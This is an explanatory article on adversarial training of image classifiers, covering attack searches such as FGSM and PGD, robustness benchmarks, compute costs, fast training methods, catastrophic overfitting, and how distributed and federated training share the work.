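# Adversarial training as a defence: what it costs at scale, and how distributed and federated training share the work

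## How adversarial training works, and how training is divided among machines

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to hostile inputs by repeatedly searching for inputs that make it fail and training it on them. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s and have since applied it to language models. Its main drawback is that the search usually takes more computation than the training itself. Engineers can divide this work among many machines with one owner, or among many owners who keep their data to themselves.

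### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer or misbehave. For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs has weights (2, −1), so that its score is 2x₁ − x₂, and it answers "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.4) scores 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, a "yes". An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.25 lowers the score most by moving each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which takes the first down to 0.25 and the second up to 0.65. The new score is 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, so the answer changes to "no".

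The limit of 0.25 is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The score fell by 0.75, which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 2 + 1. That sum includes every coordinate, so an attack can shift the score much further when the input has many coordinates. Even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that with n coordinates and an average weight size of m, an attacker can shift the score by εmn without moving any coordinate by more than ε. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the ordinary images to 99% after the attack shifted pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

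Random noise of the same size does much less damage, since its upward and downward changes mostly cancel. It is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two neural networks on noisy images, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples reduced this error rate from 89.4% to 17.9% for the same kind of network. The training procedure therefore has to search for the harmful direction.

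### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by replacing each example's loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

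Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct label. E is the average over pairs (x, y) from the data, and L is the loss. δ is the perturbation the attacker adds to x, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, usually all those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner "max" is the search for an attack, and the outer "min" is training.

The "max" is inside the average, so every training example needs its own search, which adds computation. The result of each search also depends on θ, which changes with every update. An adversarial example from an earlier pass over the data may therefore no longer fool the model, so the search has to start again.

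For a linear classifier, the inner problem has the exact solution worked out above. A deep network has no such formula, so in practice the search finds a strong perturbation that may not be the worst one. Training then takes the gradient of the loss at that perturbed input and updates θ as usual. Danskin's theorem shows that this lowers the worst-case loss when the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for typical networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

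### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

The cheapest attack search in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It contains one number per pixel, which measures how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. On the two-input classifier, the signs are (−, +), and the formula returns (0.25, 0.65), the point from the worked example. The answer is exact for that classifier, but in a deep network the loss surface is curved, so the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss near the edge of the allowed region.

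Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Despite its name, it increases the loss here.

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Run the model forward on this candidate to get the loss and backward to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, and keep the signs.
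3. Step each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project: return any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range, and keep all pixels within valid brightness values. Go back to line 2 until the steps run out.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common recipe for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The recipe takes ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, where one unit, 1/255, is the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. A pixel that starts 3 units above its original value and whose gradient sign stays positive moves to 5, then 7, then 9, and the projection brings it back to 8. Without the projection, ten steps could move it 20 units. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through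 the network, so a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

To test whether a better search could find much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network trained against PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. In the same experiments, networks trained on FGSM examples at larger perturbation budgets learned to classify those examples but showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image. Adversarial training may therefore require a larger model as well as more passes through it.

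### What TRADES changes

A model that resists attack often does worse on ordinary inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. One is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

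L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's output and x′ ranges over the inputs within the budget around x. Standard adversarial training compares the output on the altered input with the correct label. TRADES compares the output on the clean input with the label, and then penalises any difference between the clean and the altered output. That difference is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as in the version that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The attack search changes too, since it now looks for the x′ whose output differs most from f(x). At x itself the difference is zero and so is the gradient, so the search adds a little random noise first to get moving. The second term needs no label, which lets TRADES use unlabelled data.

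The factor 1/λ controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 26.5% under attack with 1/λ at 0.1. At 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 therefore added about 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about four points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only about six and lost about five.

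### How to measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless reported with the attack and the budget. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

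A model's true robust accuracy counts only the inputs that no allowed perturbation can make it misclassify. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because a different perturbation may succeed where the attack failed. If the attack is weak or badly tuned, the measured accuracy will be too high.

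*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third looks for the smallest change that flips the class, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. An input counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. The TRADES model fell from 56.43% to 53.08%, and one other defence fell from 31.4% to zero.

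Some of the inflated numbers came from networks whose gradients were useless to the attacker. If a network's raw scores are very large, its predicted probability for the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even though the network is no safer. One CIFAR-10 model in the comparison had 79.67% accuracy against AutoAttack's PGD with the usual loss, but 40.22% against all four attacks together.

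RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and has separate rankings for other kinds of change. Its organisers exclude models that give zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop when classifying, because no standard test of such models is reliable. They also invite attacks designed for a particular defence and record the lowest accuracy anyone obtains. In 2024, when clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues' best model set a record of 74% under AutoAttack.

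*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that simple detection software would catch nearly all of AutoAttack's changes at 8/255. This is a fair objection to using the scores to predict how a model would fare against real attacks, but it matters less when comparing two training methods under the same conditions.

The usual measure for language models is attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wants, such as giving instructions it should withhold. A person or another model has to judge each reply. The rate also depends on how evaluators count attempts, because an attacker with fifty tries at each request will succeed on more requests than one with a single try.

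These figures hold only for the attacks and budget tested. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower the two-input classifier's score only to 0.3, which leaves its answer unchanged, but a budget of 0.25 changes the answer. Trained networks behave similarly. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.3 and found that its accuracy held for attacks up to that size but dropped sharply soon after. A per-pixel budget also doesn't cover rotated or recoloured images, which may change many pixels by a large amount while looking harmless to a person. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient. When a new kind of attack appears, the old score doesn't show how well the network will resist it, and the developer may have to search and train again.

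### Two ways to divide training

The most common way to use many machines is data-parallel training. Every machine holds the same copy of the model and takes a different slice of the current batch of examples. Each computes a gradient from its slice, the machines average these gradients, and each applies the same update to its copy. The averaging can go through a central server, or the machines can exchange gradients directly, in an operation called an all-reduce. If the slices are equal in size, the average gradient is in principle the one a single machine would have computed from the whole batch.

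Adversarial training fits easily into this scheme because the attack search for each image is independent of the others. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which each machine searches for adversarial examples within its own slice of the data and communicates only when it has a gradient to send. With M machines, the batch is M times larger, so one pass over the data gives 1/M as many updates, and accuracy can fall unless engineers adjust the learning rate.

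Federated averaging combines weights where data-parallel training combines gradients. In each communication round, a server sends the current model to a set of clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a while, often for many updates, and returns the new weights. The data stay where they are. The server then averages the weights, usually in proportion to the number of examples each client holds:

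w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

where w_k is the set of weights from client k, n_k is its number of examples and K is the number of clients. Take two clients and a single weight that starts the round at 1.0. Client A has 300 examples and returns 1.2, while client B has 100 examples and returns 0.8. The new shared weight is (300 × 1.2 + 100 × 0.8) / 400 = 1.1. An unweighted average would have given 1.0 and cancelled the round's work.

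If each client makes only one plain gradient update per round, averaging weights is equivalent to averaging gradients. With more local updates, the two differ because each client computes its later gradients on a model that has already moved away from the others. In adversarial training, each client also searches for attacks against that local model. Accuracy tends to fall when the clients' data differ, because local updates then move their models in different directions.

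Federated training alone does not make a model robust. In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) applied ordinary federated averaging to handwritten characters from 3,500 users. The resulting model had a clean accuracy of 82.61% and a robust accuracy of zero. To make the model robust, the clients have to run the attack search themselves.

### Computation, time and data

Discussions of scale often confuse three problems that need different remedies. Total computation is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the whole job, and it largely determines the bill for hardware and electricity. Elapsed time is how long the developer waits for the finished model. Access to data is whether the training procedure can use examples that their owners may be unable or unwilling to hand over.

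Suppose that ordinary training takes 100 hours on one machine and that a ten-step attack search multiplies the computation by nine, to 900 machine-hours. Nine machines working in perfect parallel would finish in 100 hours, but the developer would still pay for 900 machine-hours, and in practice for somewhat more because the machines spend time communicating. An attack search that needed less computation would reduce the total machine-hours.

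Neither remedy helps a developer who wants to train on scans that several hospitals refuse to release. Federated training can make those scans usable, but the attack search still takes as much computation as before, and each hospital must now run it on whatever hardware it has.

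## What the attack search costs, and ways to shorten it

### Counting one training step

An ordinary training step makes one forward and one backward pass. PGD adds another such pair for every attack step, so K attack steps bring the total to K + 1 pairs. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule and puts the slowdown from adversarial training at 3 to 30 times, depending on the number of attack steps, with two steps giving the lower figure. An ImageNet model from the same year is at the upper end. Its developers used 30 attack steps, which took 31 times the computation of ordinary training, and needed 128 GPUs.

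The rule's estimate is somewhat too high, because an attack step takes less computation than a weight update. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. On the backward pass, the software uses the gradient for the layer's output to compute two more gradients, one for the weights, which it needs for the update, and one for the layer's input, which it needs to continue to the previous layer. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication, so a full backward pass takes about as much as two forward passes, and an ordinary training step takes about as much as three.

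The weights stay fixed during the attack search, so the software can skip computing their gradients. Each attack step then takes as much compute as two forward passes instead of three, and a training step with K attack steps takes (2K + 3)/3 times as much as an ordinary one. For ten attack steps, that is 7.7 times as much, compared with 11 under the rough rule.

Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at their factor of nine in the same way, with some extra passes for the TRADES loss. Measured in forward passes, their training step consists of:

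- 20 for the attack search, two for each of the ten steps
- 1 for the model's output on the clean image, which the search compares with its output on the altered one
- 2 to run both images through the model again for the loss
- 4 for the final backward pass, twice the usual amount because the loss depends on both images

The total is 27, nine times the 3 for an ordinary step, and a software counter run on the actual training loop gave the same number. One forward pass is redundant because the program could reuse the clean output from the search in the loss. That would cut the total to 26, or 8.7 times an ordinary step.

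Clock times vary more than these counts. In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, seven-step training took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780. The ratio is 6.9, between the finer count of 5.7 and the rough count of 8. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured 2,713 minutes for ten-step training and 233 for ordinary training, a ratio of 11.6, which is above both counts. Code that computes weight gradients during the attack and then discards them loses the saving, and running time depends on more than arithmetic. The factor of nine is best read as a count of operations that a careful implementation can achieve.

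### Attack steps have to run in order

PGD recomputes the gradient at each new candidate image, so each attack step has to wait for the previous one to finish. An ordinary training step has two passes in sequence, while one with ten attack steps has 22.

Extra machines can split the images in a batch or try several random starting points at once. This shortens each pass, but all 22 passes still have to run one after another. The next batch also has to wait, because its attack search should use the weights that the current update produces. Extra hardware can therefore reduce the elapsed time only up to a limit. Removing attack steps reduces both elapsed time and total computation, which is why researchers have put so much work into shortening the search.

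The simplest way to shorten the search is to take fewer steps, but this can greatly reduce robustness. When Zhang and colleagues cut the search from forty steps to ten on handwritten digits, accuracy against a forty-step attack fell from 96.6% to 77.0%. With five steps, it was 42.4%. The three methods below are meant to use fewer passes while keeping more of the search's strength.

### "Free" adversarial training

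The backward pass that produces the gradient for the weights has already done nearly all the work needed for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Standard adversarial training throws this second gradient away at each weight update. Shafahi and colleagues use both:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels.
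3. Update the weights with the first gradient.
4. Move every pixel of δ by the full budget ε in the direction of the sign of the second gradient, and clip δ to the budget.
5. Repeat with the same batch until it has been used m times, then go on to the next batch and carry δ over as its starting point.

Replaying each batch m times would multiply the computation by m, so the number of passes through the dataset is divided by m. With m = 8, 200 passes become 25, and the number of weight updates stays the same. The attack is less accurate than PGD because each perturbation comes from weights that are one update old, and the first perturbation for a new batch was made for different images. Repeated updates on one batch can also make the model worse at what it learned from other batches, and Shafahi and colleagues found that clean accuracy dropped sharply at large values of m.

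"Adversarial Training for Free!" (2019) reports results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Training with eight replays of each minibatch took 785 minutes and gave 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% robust accuracy against twenty-step PGD. Seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes and gave 87.3% and 45.8%. Two replays gave only 33.9% robust accuracy.

The results on ImageNet were more mixed. With a small budget of 2/255, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network with 50 layers) trained in under 50 hours on four GPUs and reached 43.4% accuracy against a hundred-step attack and 64.4% on clean images. At 4/255, "free" training reached 31.8% in 3,016 minutes, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% in 10,435 minutes. With the larger ResNet-152, "free" training reached 36.0%, but this network takes about 2.4 times as long to train as ResNet-50, so the time saved over two-step PGD training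 falls from about 70% to about 30%.

Whether the method is "free" also depends on what it is compared with. It took 785 minutes, about as long as an ordinary training run of 780, but that ordinary run was itself slow. *Fast is better than free* (2020), by Wong, Rice and Kolter, points out that ordinary training can produce a CIFAR-10 classifier in minutes and an ImageNet classifier in hours, whereas "free" training took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet.

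### YOPO: most steps in the first layer

YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", uses the fact that a change to the pixels affects the rest of the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels is the product of two factors. The first, p, measures how the loss changes with the first layer's output, and computing it takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. The second measures how the first layer's output changes with the pixels, and involves only that layer.

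YOPO-m-n runs m rounds, each of which computes p once and holds it fixed for n updates of the pixels. YOPO-5-2, for example, updates the pixels ten times, as ten-step PGD does, but makes only five full forward and backward passes. It also collects a gradient for the weights on each full pass and applies the sum in one update. The intermediate adversarial examples therefore contribute to training, whereas PGD trains only on the last one.

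The approximation gets worse as the pixels move away from the point where p was computed. If the first layer is linear, the second factor doesn't change either, so the n updates that reuse p all point the same way and amount to one longer step. The quality of the attack therefore depends mainly on m.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using a Wide ResNet-34, a larger network than most of the networks in the later comparisons below. They measured robust accuracy against twenty-step PGD.

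| Training method | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 233 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 1,134 | 90.1% | 39.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 2,713 | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| "Free", 8 replays | 667 | 86.3% | 47.0% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 299 | 87.3% | 43.0% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 476 | 86.7% | 48.0% |

YOPO-5-3 was as robust as ten-step PGD in less than a fifth of the time. The reduced computation per attack step explains only part of the speedup. Zhang and colleagues say that one pass through the data with YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation as one with five-step PGD, and five-step PGD training took 1,574 minutes. YOPO must therefore have needed only about a third as many passes as five-step PGD, which fits their suggestion that using the intermediate examples makes training converge faster. The lead over "free" training was small and depended on settings. With the same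 network and batch size, Shafahi and colleagues also reached 48.0%.

### Fast adversarial training: one step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter cut the attack search to a single step. Their method, usually called fast adversarial training or FGSM-RS, picks a random perturbation within the budget, takes one FGSM step from there, clips the result to the budget and trains on it. By the finer count, each training step takes as much compute as five forward passes, or 1.7 times as much as an ordinary training step.

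Networks trained on plain single-step FGSM examples had failed against PGD. The random start was meant to fix this with almost no extra computation. It helps, but the results are unreliable. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods using the same networks, schedule and data, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three random seeds for each. On CIFAR-10, with the small network ResNet-18, FGSM-RS took 1,902 seconds and averaged 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final model, took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.5%. The standard deviation between runs was 5.3 points for FGSM-RS and 0.15 for PGD.

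Pan and Yao didn't include YOPO in their comparison, but "free" training took 1,979 seconds and reached 44.3%. This is weaker than the 2019 result, in which it matched PGD training. One reason is that weight averaging has improved the baseline, raising PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% while adding about 1% to its running time.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The results for FGSM-RS vary widely because of a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through single-step training, a network can lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one pass through the data, while still resisting the single-step attack used in training.

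Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saving the weights at short intervals. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch (one pass through the data), and the sharpest part of the fall lasted about 75 batches. Between two saved models 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy against the training attack would have thought the run was going well. Across three random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 of a planned 100.

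A network can resist one large step and still fail against several small ones. Suppose an attack can change a single pixel by up to 8 units, and the loss is 1.0 at the pixel's original value, 3.0 at 4 units above it and 0.5 at 8 units above it. The gradient at the original value points upwards, so FGSM moves the full 8 units and reaches a point where the loss is lower than before. PGD moves 2 units at a time and stays near 4, where the loss is high. Training on the point FGSM found does nothing to lower the loss at the point PGD found.

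The main explanation of catastrophic overfitting goes back to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). A single step finds a strong attack only while the loss is nearly linear within the budget, which keeps the gradient pointing in much the same direction throughout. Once the gradients at neighbouring points diverge, the attack search stops finding harmful inputs, and the network is in effect training on clean images. Pan's measurements fit this account. He compared the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and the figure fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse.

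*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a thesis, reports a related warning sign. Before the collapse, the attack already lowers the loss on a few training images, as with the pixel above. These "abnormal adversarial examples" show that the loss surface has started to distort while the network is still robust.

Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features it used for several classes at once. But the paper compares networks before and after the collapse, so the loss of features could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the failure to a backdoor,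 where a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger in its input. Here the trigger would be the pattern the training attack leaves on an image. Both accounts are compatible with the geometric one, which has the most direct support from measurements and led to the most remedies.

### Detecting the collapse

To detect catastrophic overfitting, a developer has to test the model against a stronger attack than the one used in training. Pan counts a collapse when accuracy against ten-step PGD on held-out images drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while accuracy against FGSM remains above 30%.

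This check takes fairly little compute because it needs only a small sample. Ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images takes about 21,000 forward passes per epoch, including a final pass to classify the results. Single-step training on the other 49,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 245,000, so the check adds around 9%.

A weaker check can be worse than none because it can make a vulnerable network look robust. When Pan tested the collapsing network with only three small PGD steps, its measured accuracy rose to 86%, although ten steps defeated it. Even ten steps can miss this weakness. In Pan and Yao's comparison, ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD but 32.5% against AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run had failed.

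The check also lets a developer stop at the last robust model. Pan and Yao select the saved model with the best validation accuracy against PGD, so plain FGSM training still scores 37.3% in their results rather than zero. But if the collapse comes at epoch 20 of 100, this discards most of the training run, and the selected model is about 13 points less robust than one from PGD training with weight averaging.

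### Remedies and what they cost

Some remedies add randomness to the attack. N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and, as *SORA* (2026) explains in a review of earlier methods, drops the clipping step. This adds almost no computation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign targets the suspected cause directly by adding a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction. Training on this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes much more computation than an ordinary backward pass. LIET removes information about the correct label that the network could otherwise exploit during training.

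Pan and Yao's results show how much of the original saving each remedy keeps. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and ± marks the standard deviation.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, seconds | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 28,573 | 19.8 ± 0.2% |
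| FGSM | 1,996 | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 8,109 | 14.9 ± 3.8% |
| FGSM-RS | 1,902 | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 8,129 | 16.3 ± 0.7% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 8,163 | 18.8 ± 0.1% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 35,944 | 17.9 ± 0.2% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 11,463 | 19.9 ± 0.1% |

GradAlign gives stable results but loses most of the time saved over PGD training on CIFAR-10, and it is slower than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM reaches similar or higher accuracy than GradAlign in a third of the time or less. LIET comes within half a point of PGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and matches it on Tiny-ImageNet, in about 40% of the time. Pan and Yao are also among LIET's developers, but they have published the code and settings for every method, so other researchers can check the comparison.

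Some fast methods save time but use more memory. FGSM-PGI uses perturbations from earlier in training as starting points for new ones. It reached 49.9% on CIFAR-10 in 2,647 seconds, but on Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, about four times as much as plain FGSM. A developer whose GPUs are already full would have to use smaller batches or buy larger machines.

A remedy that works on one dataset may also fail on another. The 2025 thesis proposes a penalty on abnormal adversarial examples and reports that it eliminates catastrophic overfitting with negligible extra computation. In Pan and Yao's tests, a version combined with N-FGSM did well on CIFAR-10, reaching 47.4% in 1,864 seconds. But Pan's later results for it on Tiny-ImageNet average 8.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. NuAT, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered images, fell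 from 50.1% on CIFAR-10 to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. PGD with weight averaging reaches 26.9% on CIFAR-100.

### Resetting the weights

Pan's 2026 paper took a network's weights after a collapse and the running average of its weights at the same moment, and moved from one to the other in small steps. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, although the collapsed weights had lost 69–77% of their robustness. Because the loss is almost the same for the robust and the collapsed network, training has little tendency to correct a drift towards collapse.

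The running average of the weights responds slowly to a collapse. After each batch it keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the new weights, so the 75 batches of the sharpest fall make up less than 4% of it. In Pan's experiment, the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy against PGD throughout the collapse. His remedy is to check validation accuracy after each epoch and, if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, replace the current weights with their average.

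He combined this rule with a training loss that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none collapsed with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the rule was 50.45%, level with PGD training. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 for the best of the faster single-step methods and about two for PGD. The extra time over the single-step methods comes from the training loss, which needs an additional forward pass. The reset adds no passes, because the benchmark's procedure already includes the validation check.

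The rule is sensitive to its threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already drifted too far, and the same run ended at 7.9%. The method also fails with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In another case, a network lost its robustness on the test set while its validation accuracy against PGD stayed high, so the rule had no drop to detect.

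Catastrophic overfitting is therefore manageable on small images, but nobody has solved it in general. Developers can now get close to the robustness of PGD training in a third to a half of the time if they tune the faster method for the dataset and test the result with a strong attack. A method that takes 2,600 seconds a run can fail once, start again and still finish before PGD, which takes 7,000 seconds, but not if it fails twice. Most of the evidence comes from ResNet-18 and similar networks, and a failed run wastes far more computing time with a large model. Large projects can reduce the risk by training on weak attacks first and strong ones later, as the AdvXL project does.

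### Covering several kinds of attack

All the methods above shorten the search for attacks limited by a per-pixel budget, known as an L∞ budget. Another common limit, called L2, applies to the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. Each budget allows some images that the other rules out. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single coordinate by 0.5, about 16 times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. But it doesn't allow the attacker to change all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, because the overall size would be about 1.7.

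Adversarial training gives limited protection against attacks with a different kind of budget from those used in training. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that robustness drops sharply against such attacks, and that improving robustness to L∞ attacks usually reduces robustness to L2 attacks. A developer who wants robustness to both therefore has to search for both kinds of attack during training.

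The compute needed to train against both L∞ and L2 attacks depends on how the developer combines the two searches. Ten PGD steps and a weight update take as much compute as 23 forward passes. Searching for both attacks on each image and training on both results takes 46, or about 15 times an ordinary training step. Training only on the more harmful of the two saves one update and brings the total to about 43, since both searches still have to run. Choosing one kind of attack at random for each batch keeps the total at 23, but the model trains on half as many examples of each kind in the same number of steps.

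Wang and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the network for each kind of attack. The copies share an architecture but can have their own losses and learning rates. A global model keeps a running average of their weights, and after an initial period the copies restart from it at regular intervals. The procedure resembles federated averaging, with kinds of attack in place of data owners. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more computation than before. Training still requires a search for every kind of attack on every batch. With one copy for L∞ attacks, one for L2 attacks and one for clean images, training would take about 49 forward passes per batch if both searches used ten steps.

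Single-step attacks need less computation per search, but the number of searches grows in the same way. Training on one FGSM example of each kind would take 10 forward passes instead of 5, and each kind would need its own check for catastrophic overfitting.

A larger perturbation budget can use the same number of attack steps, so it mostly lowers accuracy rather than adding computation. When Shafahi and colleagues doubled the budget for their ImageNet model from 2/255 to 4/255, its clean accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.2%, and its robust accuracy at the budget used in training fell from 43.4% to 31.8%.

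## What more computation and data buy for image classifiers

A shorter attack search lets a developer train the same model with less computation, or use the saved computation to train a larger network on more images. The groups that set accuracy records have mostly chosen to use more computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and that the best models were often very large ones from industrial laboratories. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, to try to estimate how much further scaling can raise accuracy under attack.

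### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, a common type of image network, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they produced more with generative models trained on those images. They used seven generator settings and between 5 million and 100 million images per run. Each run used almost every image only once, so a larger dataset added new images rather than repeats. The whole project took 238 training runs and over 10²² FLOPs.

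The seven settings gave images of different quality, which the researchers measured with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower value means a closer match, and a perfect generator would score zero. Their worst generator had an FID of 35.5 and their best 1.65.

They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the TRADES loss on the test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but neither affects E′, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the images:

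B′ = B · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16

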